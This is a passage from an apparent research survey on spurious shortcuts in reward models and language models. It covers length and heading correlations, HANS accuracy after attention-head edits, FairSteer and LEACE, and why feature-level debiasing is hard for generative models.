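The study shows correlations in the data but does not test whether any reward model uses them. The direction of a correlation can also differ between datasets. In the Focus part, for example, long answers are usually rejected, so a reward model that had learned to favour length elsewhere would do badly there. Researchers could test whether a reward model uses the apology or the headings by applying UNMASK's editing step to them and measuring the change in the model's score.

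The search tried 95 candidate patterns in the part that tests precise instruction-following and found none that were reliable. Shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple test on the text, such as a confident tone, could still exist.

### Why few feature-level methods have reached generative models

Few experiments change the internal vectors of generative models and then measure HANS accuracy. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* amplified several attention heads in Gemma 3 1B. Attention heads pass information between words, and these ones help the model connect a word such as "what" with its place in the sentence. Multiplying their output by 1.5 raised HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%. The edit strengthens a useful feature without removing the shortcut, and accuracy remains close to the 50% that a constant answer would achieve.

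Feng and colleagues report that FairSteer, a method that adjusts directions linked to social bias, lowered the HANS score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 57.1% to 55.9%. This is unsurprising because FairSteer does not target word overlap, the shortcut HANS tests. Among the training methods, InterpoLated Learning has improved T5-3B, a generative model, but DCT has no published test on one.

Outside researchers cannot apply feature-level debiasing to a hosted model such as GPT-4o, because they can send it prompts but cannot read or edit its internal vectors. They can edit the vectors of open models, but it is less clear which one to change than in a BERT classifier, which predicts the label from a single vector. A generative model computes new vectors at every layer for every word it reads or writes. A model that reasons before answering can also recover the shortcut from the original text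 after an edit. Editing every layer makes recovery harder but can damage the model, as LEACE did when it erased part-of-speech information throughout LLaMA 7B.

Most of the methods also need a defined task, with known labels or shortcuts. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of labels, and a property that is a shortcut in one task may be essential in another. If developers erased negation to improve NLI, for example, the model would lose information it needs to follow an instruction such as "do not include names". An edit that applies only during NLI would avoid this, but developers would need a way to recognise when a request was an NLI problem.
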